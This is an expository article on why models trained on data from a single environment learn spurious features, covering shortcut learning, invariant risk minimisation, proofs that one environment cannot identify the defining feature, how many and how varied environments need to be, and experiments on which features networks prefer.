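# Learning from a single environment: why models pick up spurious features and miss the defining ones

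## Features, labels and environments

Supervised machine learning builds a predictive program, or model, from examples rather than hand-written rules. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the model should give. A model trained on examples from a single setting can score very well there by relying on features of the input that merely accompany the correct label. In another setting, those features may no longer accompany that label, and the model then fails on cases that any person would find easy. This old problem has many names, including dataset bias, spurious correlation, shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was watching the questioner's face.

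*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about cows and camels. A neural network trains on labeled photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. It makes very few errors on these photographs but fails on straightforward pictures of cows on a beach. It has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, which is a simpler rule than the one intended. Models have failed in the same way on real photographs of animals in unfamiliar places.

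A feature is any property of an input that a model could use to predict the label, such as the outline of the animal or the colour of the ground. The outline is a defining feature because it makes the label correct in every setting the designer cares about. Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts "cow" in these pictures but may not elsewhere. The photographs come from one environment, which is a setting that generates data and in which the relations between features and labels stay fixed. A single hospital is an environment, and so is a video game in which the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The beach pictures are out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from conditions that differ from those in training. If the collection had included a few cows on sand, those pictures would have been counter-examples, in which the spurious feature and the defining feature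 point to different labels.

Nothing in ordinary training discourages the use of grass. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks from all the rules $f$ that the model can express the one with the smallest average error on the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong answer. The formula measures only errors, so if every cow stands on grass and no camel does, a rule that detects grass has the same average error as a rule that detects cows.

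The usual safeguard is to set aside some of the examples at random, train on the rest, and test the model on those set aside. This catches a model that has memorised its training pictures, but not one that detects grass, because a random split puts cows on grass into the test set in the same proportion as into the training set. Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling the environments together discards evidence. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The difference is a sign that grass is not a stable mark of cows, but researchers can see it only if they keep an environment label, a record of which environment each example came from.

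A single environment provides no comparison that could separate the defining feature from a spurious one. The defining feature is then provably not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data from that environment would not reveal it, so more pictures from the same pastures do not help. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data.

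### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the most widely used definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding tests. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate the two, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the stars and moons to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

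The network was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, which made position easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have used this shortcut. Such a network would have learned some other rule from the same pictures.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" arranges decision rules as nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also fit held-out data from the same distribution, and a few of those keep working when conditions change. Shortcuts pass the held-out test but fail when conditions change. The choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", so a test exposes a shortcut only if somebody has thought to vary the right feature. For example, if the task is to tell stars from moons, randomly varying their size would expose a rule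 that counts pixels but not one that relies on location.

In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) count a spurious feature as a potential shortcut only if it is easier for a given model to predict than the label. They measure ease by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer for an input settles. In one experiment they stacked two small pictures so that each half matched the label perfectly. The lower half, a coat or a dress, was the defining feature, which they call "core". When the upper half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to predict than clothing, the network scored 99.95% on held-out pictures but 50.75%, about chance, after the researchers blanked out the digit. When the upper half was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to predict than clothing, the network scored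 99.12% on held-out pictures and 98.95% after they blanked out the photograph. The two held-out scores differed by less than a percentage point, although only the second network had learned to recognise the clothes.

Theory gives some support to the idea that ease matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a small network, when the spurious correlation is as strong as it can be, a simple spurious feature competes with a more complicated true one and eventually suppresses it. But ease has problems as a definition. In another experiment by Murali and colleagues, the spurious feature was a white patch, the easiest they tried, and the core feature was a handwritten digit. Accuracy without the patch averaged 69%, with a spread of 20 points over four runs, which indicates partial reliance on the patch. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,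 and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) also cites work in which networks learned spurious features that were no easier than the relevant ones. And since ease depends on the network, someone gathering data cannot know in advance which features would qualify. The narrower definition merges the question of which rules the data permit with the question of which of them a particular network learns, while the wider definition keeps them separate.

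### Three ways in which variation can be missing

What the data permit depends on what varied while they were being gathered. Variation can be missing in three ways.

1. A spurious feature always or nearly always agrees with the label: every square in the training pictures is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue.
2. A feature never changes at all during training: every photograph of a cow or a camel shows the animal in daylight.
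3. The task never changes, so whatever distinguishes it from other tasks is constant: every bird photograph comes with the question of which kind of bird it shows, and never with the question of which habitat.

The coloured shapes come from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025). A rule based on colour does as well on them as a rule based on shape. The word "nearly" in (1) matters because even a few red hearts would be counter-examples, and enough of them would make the data favour one rule over the other, though a network may still not learn the favoured rule. The same coincidence can arise for an agent, a model that acts to earn reward. If the coin always lies at the right-hand end, the agent can earn full reward in training by pursuing the proxy goal "go right" instead of the intended goal.

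Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of such coincidences. Some correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, because waterbirds spend their time there. Others come from how the data was gathered, such as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. More careful sampling removes the signature, but the correlation with water remains unless the collector looks for waterbirds on dry land.

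A constant feature, as in (2), causes a different problem. Daylight that never varies cannot predict the label, so the model has no correlation to exploit, but training also does not constrain what the model does at night. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tested models on colours and other attribute values that were absent from training. They required the training data to contain more than one value of the attribute, because a model needs that variation to learn to ignore it. Red and yellow shapes meet this requirement even without blue ones, but if every training shape is red, the model's treatment of blue is unpredictable.

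In (3), the task stays constant. A task is one thing to be predicted or achieved, and several tasks can share the same inputs and features. When the task is to name the bird, its plumage is relevant and the lake behind it is spurious. Steinmann and colleagues note that the reverse is true when the task is to name the habitat. A model trained on only one task has never been given a picture that calls for two different answers, so nothing in its training data separates what is specific to that task from what would apply to any task with such pictures.

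The three often occur together. For example, a collection of cow photographs may have grass under every cow, daylight in every picture and the same question asked about each one.

### What makes a feature "defining"

So far "defining" has meant whatever makes the label correct in every setting the designer cares about. This definition depends on the designer's choices, and many researchers would prefer a more objective one. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or to a third variable that drives both quantities, but few machine learning papers use this definition. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found that only 12 of the 287 papers they reviewed (4%) used a causal definition. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (126), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm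 (80) or is not one that a person would use (53), and some gave more than one of these reasons. Bell and Wang also point out that no correlation survives every conceivable change of conditions, so saying that one generalises means little without specifying the conditions it generalises to.

The causal definition does have a clear rationale. Call a feature a direct cause of the label if it enters the mechanism that produces the label. As long as that mechanism stays the same, the relation between the direct causes and the label stays the same too, whatever happens to everything else. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with a cause $X_1$, a label $Y$ and an effect $X_2$:

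$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The variance of $X_1$ is also $\sigma^2$, and $\sigma^2$ differs between environments. The best linear rule that uses only the cause, $X_1$, is $\hat{Y} = X_1$ in every environment. The best rule that also uses the effect, $X_2$, gives the cause a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and the effect a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2$ is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. The second rule is more accurate in these environments, but it relies almost entirely on the effect, so its predictions are badly wrong in an environment that sets $X_2$ to a million. On this view, a model that must generalise should use only direct causes and accept lower accuracy in the training environments.

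*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) describes a disagreement about whether the true class of a photographed object causes its features or the features cause its label. On the first view, an animal has a cow's outline because it is a cow. On the second, a human annotator looks at the outline and then writes "cow". Both views can be true of the same picture if "label" means the animal's real species in the first and the annotator's entry in the second.

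A more serious difficulty is that a label's effects can be reliable predictors of it. An illness causes its symptoms, for example, and doctors use them to diagnose it. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) avoid the word "spurious" because, if the label causes a feature, the correlation between them reflects a real causal link. They instead distinguish invariant features, whose joint distribution with the label is the same in every environment, from environmental features, whose distribution can change. In their model the label causes both kinds, so knowing that a feature is an effect of the label doesn't tell us whether it is stable across environments.

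An example in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) shows how much the choice of features can affect accuracy. A classifier that uses an unstable feature is almost perfect on the training environments and wrong half the time in a new one. A classifier that uses only the direct causes is wrong 20% of the time everywhere. A third uses only a feature downstream of the label whose mechanism happens not to change, and it makes few errors anywhere. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, describe the same choice for skin cancer. One symptom may look different between patient groups with different skin tones, while another does not. A model that uses only causes excludes both symptoms, and loses accuracy if the second symptom is stable.

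On real data, models usually do better when they keep the non-causal features, at least under the changes found in ordinary datasets. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and selected the features most likely to be causes in each. On all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models that used only the causes, both inside and outside the training domain. Adding effects of the label to the causes also helped. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that several of the supposed causes had changed their relation to the label between domains, which a true and complete set of causes should not do, while many of the other features had hardly changed.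 They also ran a simulation in which they reversed the relation between the non-causal features and the label, and the causal model did better. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results on synthetic data, where using only the causes was better only when the shift was strong.

If stability is what matters, a model that must generalise should keep any feature whose relation to the label will hold in the environments where the model will be used, whether or not the feature causes the label. But detecting stability requires comparing environments. Someone with data from only one environment therefore needs outside knowledge to identify either the stable features or the direct causes.

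Some labels may have no right set of features to find, although both views assume that one exists. "Happiness" covers genuine smiles, certain brain chemistry, saying "I am happy" in a survey, and much that people take for granted, such as being a living creature with a continuous memory. In everyday life these features go together, and the word names the whole combination, but they can occur separately. A person with paralysed face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a bored survey respondent can tick "happy" at random. A program that endlessly prints "I am happy" has one of the features and none of the others. Whether a person who cannot form new memories is happy in the full sense depends partly on how people decide to extend the word, and more data from ordinary life would not settle that.

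When a label covers a bundle of features and none of them is the true one, a model cannot generalise correctly by finding the true feature. It would have to detect that the features no longer occur together, and then either act cautiously, relying only on what is common to all plausible readings of the label, or ask a person which reading to adopt.

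## What one environment cannot settle: proofs and a worked example

A simple example with two features shows that training data can leave the defining feature undetermined. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) built an example in which the label $Y$ and the features $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each either 0 or 1. In the training data, $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ agrees 85% of the time. They also made a version with pictures of handwritten digits, in which $X_1$ is the digit's shape and $X_2$ is its colour, red or green. Calling the features shape and colour makes the argument easier to follow.

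### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the data come in equal parts from two environments, and nobody recorded which environment each example came from. Two different worlds could have produced the same data.

- In the shape world, shape is the defining feature. The label copies the shape with probability 0.75 in both environments. The colour then copies the label, with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, which averages 0.85.
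- In the colour world, colour is the defining feature. The label copies the colour with probability 0.85 in both environments. The shape then copies the label, with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which averages 0.75.

In both worlds, whether the shape matches the label is independent of whether the colour does, so the probability of each combination is the product of the two individual probabilities.

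| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Shape world | Colour world | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| yes | no | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| no | yes | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| no | no | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

The labels 0 and 1 are equally common in every row, so these four numbers determine the whole joint distribution of shape, colour and label. Someone who sees only shapes, colours and labels therefore cannot tell which world the data came from, however much they collect.

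The most accurate rule for these data predicts the label from colour alone. When shape and colour indicate the same label, that label is correct 94% of the time (0.6375 out of 0.675). When they conflict, the label indicated by colour is correct 65% of the time (0.2125 out of 0.325). Following colour is therefore the best choice in both cases, and its overall accuracy is 0.6375 + 0.2125 = 85%. Given enough examples, ERM will find this rule or something close to it.

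Suppose the model moves to a new environment where the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. In the colour world, the rule that follows colour still scores 85%, because only shape's agreement with the label has changed. In the shape world it scores 10%, while a rule that followed shape would still score 75%. If a coin toss decides which feature to follow, the expected score is 42.5% in the shape world and 47.5% in the colour world, both worse than guessing the label at random.

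Almost a third of these training examples are counter-examples, but they don't show which feature is the defining one because the labels are noisy. If the label always matched the defining feature, a single counter-example would be enough to identify the spurious one. Here each feature sometimes disagrees with the label, and the spurious feature may disagree less often.

### The general theorem

The numbers in the example are nothing special. Lin and colleagues prove that for essentially any joint distribution of features and labels, there is another process that produces exactly the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process. ("Invariant" here means a direct cause of the label.) The proof relies on the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order. With one invariant feature $X_v$ and spurious features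 $X_s$,

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

Read from left to right, the right-hand side describes how to generate the data by drawing the spurious features first, then the label given those features, and then the old invariant feature given both. Each step can be written as a fixed function of the earlier variables and independent noise, so this is a valid causal process in which the formerly spurious features cause the label. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them.

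Lin and colleagues were writing about data pooled from several environments, but the theorem applies equally to data from one, because the proof does not use the number of environments. Pooling without environment labels leaves only the average distribution, which could also have come from a single environment where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Someone who merges the records of ten hospitals and deletes the hospital names is, for this purpose, in the same position as someone with records from one hospital.

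*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives an even simpler case, in which the inputs are graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. Each graph has an invariant part, which differs from the label 20% of the time, and a spurious part, which differs from it 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. In the pooled data both parts differ from the label 20% of the time, so swapping their roles gives a second training set with the same distribution. Any learning algorithm therefore fails on at least one of the two training sets.

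To exclude such cases, Chen and colleagues assume that the invariant part and the spurious part are never equally informative about the label, and that the same part is more informative in every environment. They write that this also resolves the example of Lin and colleagues. But the shape world and the colour world both satisfy the assumption, because colour is the stronger feature in both environments of the shape world (80% and 90%, against 75% for shape) and of the colour world (85%, against 80% and 70% for shape). A learner would still need to know whether the stronger feature is the spurious one. For this, Chen and colleagues' method relies on a second model that has to be sensitive to changes of environment, so the missing information comes from the choice of that model.

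### The same digits in two versions

Lin and colleagues tested the argument on images. For the shape world they used Colored MNIST (CMNIST), an existing benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, and then a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. The colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. For the colour world Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, where the label depends on the colour and the shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test.

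They trained four methods on both versions. ERM, EIIL and LfF had no environment labels. EIIL uses a first model to guess the environments, and LfF gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which compares environments, had the true environment labels. The table gives percentage accuracy in the test environment.

| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST (label follows shape) | MCOLOR (label follows colour) |
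|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the defining feature alone | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Each of the three methods without environment labels fails on one version. EIIL matches IRM on CMNIST without the labels that IRM needs, but the MCOLOR column shows that it did so by favouring shape, which is the defining feature in CMNIST. A benchmark in which the defining feature is always of the same kind cannot distinguish a method that finds the defining feature from one that merely favours that kind of feature.

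### What IRM adds, and why it needs a second environment

IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, splits a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction. Training looks for the pair with the lowest total error, on condition that the same classifier is the best one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

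Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then $w$.

In the shape world, the condition excludes colour and allows shape. If $\Phi$ extracts only colour, the best prediction assigns probability 0.8 to the label matching the colour in one environment and 0.9 in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If $\Phi$ extracts only shape, the best prediction has probability 0.75 in both environments. In the colour world, the same condition excludes shape and allows colour. The error has to be one that rewards accurate probabilities, such as cross-entropy. If it only counted mistakes, "follow the colour" would be the best use of colour in both environments, and colour would pass in the shape world too.

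With one environment, the condition has no effect. The sum has a single term, and the condition requires $w$ to be the best classifier for $\Phi$ in that environment. Any pair that minimises the total error already meets this requirement, since otherwise a better $w$ would lower the error. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) restates IRM as choosing the predictor with the lowest error among those that are invariant across the training environments. With only one environment, shape, colour and the two together all count as invariant, so IRM reduces to ERM and chooses the rule that uses both, which has the lowest error.

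Dividing the data at random into two "environments" does not help, because both halves follow the same distribution and the condition again excludes nothing. Dividing it by some property of the examples can make the groups differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that they may differ in the wrong way. If we group the pictures in the digit example by whether colour matches the label, colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one group and never in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both, so IRM would select shape. If we instead group them by whether shape matches the label, colour agrees 85% of the time in both groups, and IRM would select colour. Anyone who can define environments from the inputs and labels can therefore obtain either answer, so the information about environments has to come from somewhere other than the examples themselves. Lin and colleagues prove a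 related result for their own method, which can reject the true invariant features if it is allowed to use the labels to form the groups.

### How many environments are enough

The digit example has one spurious feature, and two environments expose it. Real inputs may have many. Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how the requirement grows in a simplified setting, with unlimited labelled data from each of $E$ environments. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature is the label multiplied by some mean, plus Gaussian noise. The means and the noise can differ between environments only for the spurious features, which occupy $d_e$ dimensions. The model sees a linear mixture of all the features. Apart from degenerate cases, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only the invariant features if and only if

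$$E > d_e$$

The reason is that unstable features can combine into something that looks stable. For a weighted sum of the spurious features, with weights $p$ of unit length, the best classifier in environment $e$ depends only on $p \cdot \mu_e / \sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ is the vector of spurious means and $\sigma_e^2$ is the noise variance. To make the best classifier the same everywhere, the weights must give this ratio the same value in every environment, which gives one linear equation per environment. With at least as many weights as equations, a solution generally exists. The resulting sum satisfies IRM's condition although every feature in it is unstable, and because the sum carries extra information about the label, IRM selects a model that includes it over one that doesn't. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even a model using only spurious features can satisfy the condition and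 make fewer training errors than the best invariant model.

By this count, X-rays with fifty spurious dimensions would require data from 51 hospitals. Data from one hospital would not be enough even with a single spurious dimension.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) simulates how adding an environment narrows the choice of invariant features. With two features and two environments, both the first feature alone and the two features together count as invariant. Adding a third environment leaves only the first feature in one simulation and only the pair in another.

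Arjovsky and colleagues had proved an earlier result of this kind. For an input with $d$ dimensions and a representation of rank $r$ (roughly, one that keeps $r$ independent features), about $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different environments are enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that for high-dimensional inputs such as images, this can mean roughly as many environments as input dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues called their theorem pessimistic and said that two environments were often enough in their experiments. On Colored MNIST, their IRM model trained on two environments and scored 66.9% in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ERM. A model that ignores colour can score at most 75%.

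The success with two environments is what the threshold would suggest, because colour on these digits amounts to one spurious dimension, although the theorem covers only linear mixtures, not pixels. Another experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the threshold. It had ten spurious dimensions and only three environments, and IRM still came closer to the correct weights than ERM in all eight variants. But the task was to predict a number instead of a class, a single quantity controlled all the differences between environments, and coming closer than ERM is a weaker result than removing the spurious features completely.

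Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of environments needed much further. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that three environments, a base and two others, are enough to identify the causal graph (which variables cause which) for a broad class of models with any number of variables. The proof assumes that every causal mechanism stays the same across environments and that only the distribution of the mechanisms' random inputs changes. By contrast, Rosenfeld and colleagues allow the environment to change how the label produces each spurious feature, so each new environment provides less information.

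If the features reach the model through a non-linear transformation, as they do in photographs, having many training environments is no longer enough to rule out a model that relies on spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to those of the training environments, and all the features on other inputs. In high dimensions, it uses only the invariant features on almost every training example, so it looks invariant in training and very nearly satisfies the usual practical version of IRM, which replaces the invariance condition with a penalty. In an environment sufficiently far from the training ones, it makes the same predictions as ERM, and if the spurious correlations are reversed there, it can be wrong on almost every example. The construction proves that the penalty permits such a model, but not that training would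 produce one.

### How different the environments must be

A count of environments also ignores how much they differ. Two hospitals with nearly identical practices provide little more evidence than one. Zhou, Li and colleagues measure the difference between environments with a separation parameter $\gamma$ in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026). They compare each spurious feature's average value, given the invariant features, across environments. In the simplest case, $\gamma$ is the largest difference in this average between any two environments for any spurious feature.

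If $\gamma$ is zero, the invariant features can be unidentifiable even with unlimited data. Zhou and colleagues prove that they are unidentifiable in a model where environments differ only in how strongly the label influences the spurious features. A single environment is the extreme case, because there is nothing for an average to move between and $\gamma$ is zero by definition. If $\gamma$ is above zero and the environments vary enough, recovery becomes possible once the number of examples per environment passes a critical value:

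$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the total number of dimensions, $k$ the number of invariant ones and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Every method's worst-case error stays above a fixed level with fewer than half of $n^*$ examples, while at least one method's error shrinks as examples are added beyond twice $n^*$. Because $n^*$ depends on the square of $\gamma$, environments that differ half as much require four times the data. Zhou and colleagues use the difference in colour agreement as a stand-in for $\gamma$ on coloured digits. By that measure, environments with 60% and 100% agreement should need about a sixteenth as many pictures as environments with 80% and 90%.

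They conclude that the number of environments matters less than their diversity. However, the formula assumes that the environments vary in every spurious direction, and a set of environments has at most $|\mathcal{E}| - 1$ independent differences. Covering all $d-k$ spurious directions therefore requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same threshold as Rosenfeld and colleagues'. Fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

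The simulations by Zhou and colleagues had such a structure. Their data came from four environments and had 20 features in separate columns, four of them invariant, so a method only had to pick the right columns. The share of picked features that were truly invariant was 20% when $\gamma$ was 0.1, the same as for random picking, and 100% when $\gamma$ was 0.6. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised this share from 70% to 100%.

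On coloured digits, IRM's accuracy on the group of pictures it classified worst rose from 61% when $\gamma$ was zero to 84% when it was 0.8. ERM's rose from 54% to 76%. IRM's lead when $\gamma$ was zero is odd, because the environments were then identical and it had no differences between them to use. Some of IRM's advantage in these experiments probably comes from another effect of the penalty on training.

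Zhou and colleagues also show that features can be computationally hard to find even when they are identifiable. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can find a hidden combination of a few columns that predicts the label. Under this assumption, they construct data from as few as two environments in which the invariant direction is identifiable. An exhaustive search would find it from a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time method could. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

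This barrier is a worst-case result, and it rests on an assumption that known results on related problems motivate but do not prove. The spurious feature in the construction is a single added column whose relation to the label visibly changes between environments. The hard part is finding the invariant direction among the other columns. So the result shows that defining features can be hard to find even with suitable data, not that spurious ones are hard to detect.

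### A feature that never varies

Shape and colour both varied in the training data. A feature that stays constant throughout training, such as daylight in every photograph, raises an older problem. In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a riddle about induction, which *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates with a date in the near future. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support contradictory predictions about the colour of emeralds in 2031.

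Goodman argued that "grue" is more complicated than "green" only in a vocabulary that starts with "green" and "blue", where defining "grue" requires a date. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue until 2030 and green afterwards. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards", so they would find "green" more complicated.

Aaronson and colleagues apply the riddle to machine learning. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training picture. Let $x_1$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $x_2$ be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule is $x_1$. Another rule is $x_1 \oplus x_2$ ("$x_1$ XOR $x_2$"), which gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Since $x_2$ is 0 in every training picture, the two rules give the same answers there, and both fit perfectly.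 On pictures with a yellow pixel, the XOR rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

Nobody expects a real network to do this. Aaronson and colleagues explain why with a preference for sparse rules, which depend on few features. The intended rule uses one feature and the XOR rule uses two. They prove that such a preference is enough for some kinds of generalisation. Suppose that there are $n$ features, that the true rule $f$ uses at most $k$ of them, and that the learner considers only rules that use at most $k$. Let the number of training examples be at least

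$$m = C\,\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}_k) + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}_k)$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the rules on $k$ given features are. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ that the learner considers and that fits all the training examples agrees with the true rule on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of new inputs. This holds in any environment where the features used by $f$ or by $h$ have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change arbitrarily.

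Neither rule depends on the other features, so changing them cannot affect how often the two rules disagree. The standard bound for a single distribution then completes the proof. The term $k \log n$ arises from not knowing which features matter, and it only doubles when the number of candidate features grows from a thousand to a million.

If $k$ is 1, the rules considered don't include the XOR rule, and the red pixel is harmless. If $k$ is 2, they do include it. The theorem still holds for it, but only in environments where the pixel stays red. A learner therefore needs a tight limit on the number of features, or must choose the sparsest rule that fits.

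Sparsity also depends on what counts as a feature, so Goodman's answer still applies. If the inputs came as $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_2$, the XOR rule would use one feature and the intended rule would use two. Aaronson and colleagues accept this and assume that we observe the world through distinguished features, such as sights and sounds. They also prove a version that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, in which a rule is simple if it depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. But for inputs of 0 and 1, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ is 1 exactly when the single sum $x_1 + x_2$ equals 1, so the XOR rule counts as being as simple as the intended one unless the learner also restricts which functions of the sum it may use.

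An experiment on census data illustrates the benefit of sparsity. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on people in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on people in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of 711 columns each model used. Accuracy in Texas was highest, at 86.8%, with about 100 columns, and fell to 77.3% with about 700. On held-out data from California, accuracy was 87.5% with about 100 columns and 87.6% with about 700, so testing only in California would not have revealed the drop. The experiment shows an association between sparsity and accuracy in Texas. It does not test the theorem's condition, because that would require knowing the true rule.

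The red pixel was harmless because the bad rule needed an extra feature. But when a spurious feature always agrees with the defining one, a rule can use the spurious feature alone. If every cow stands on grass and no camel does, the outline rule and the grass rule each use one feature, so preferring fewer features doesn't favor either one. If the true rule uses the outline and the learned rule uses grass, the theorem's guarantee covers only environments where outline and grass have the same joint distribution as in training. Cows still stand on grass in those environments, so the guarantee doesn't extend to cows on a beach.

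### Possible worlds and likely ones

The impossibility proofs show that no method succeeds in every world that could have produced the data. They treat the shape world and the colour world alike, as they do green and grue emeralds, and don't show which worlds are common. A person who asks for a digit classifier almost always wants it to classify by shape. EIIL's preference for shape gave it a very poor score on MCOLOR, but would serve that person well. With data from only one environment, a method needs some such preference to choose between features. How often a given preference is right in our world is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on which features networks tend to learn.

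## Which feature a network learns when several fit the data

To find out which features networks tend to learn, researchers make images in which two features, such as colour and shape, both predict the label. They train a network on these images, then test it on images in which colour and shape point to different labels. Its answers show which feature it relies on. Because the researchers control how well each feature predicts the label, any greater reliance on one feature that this doesn't explain must come from the network and the way it was trained.

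### Features that predict equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, modelled their experiment on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which psychologists ask people to sort cards without telling them whether the rule concerns colour, shape or number. The training images showed simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so a network could get a perfect score using any one of the four. The test images contained every combination of these features. With three classes, a network that relies on colour alone scores 100% on the test images if they are labelled by colour, and 33.3% if they are labelled by any other feature.

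Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. All three relied mainly on colour and scored near 100% when the correct answers depended on it. The fully connected network and the transformer ignored the other features, while the convolutional network also learned a little about size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, size took its place. The ranking stayed much the same when they repeated the training ten times from different random starting weights.

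On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender and on gender more than age, but these differences were less pronounced. None of the three features could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on the training combinations, so the networks must also have been using something unlabelled in the photographs.

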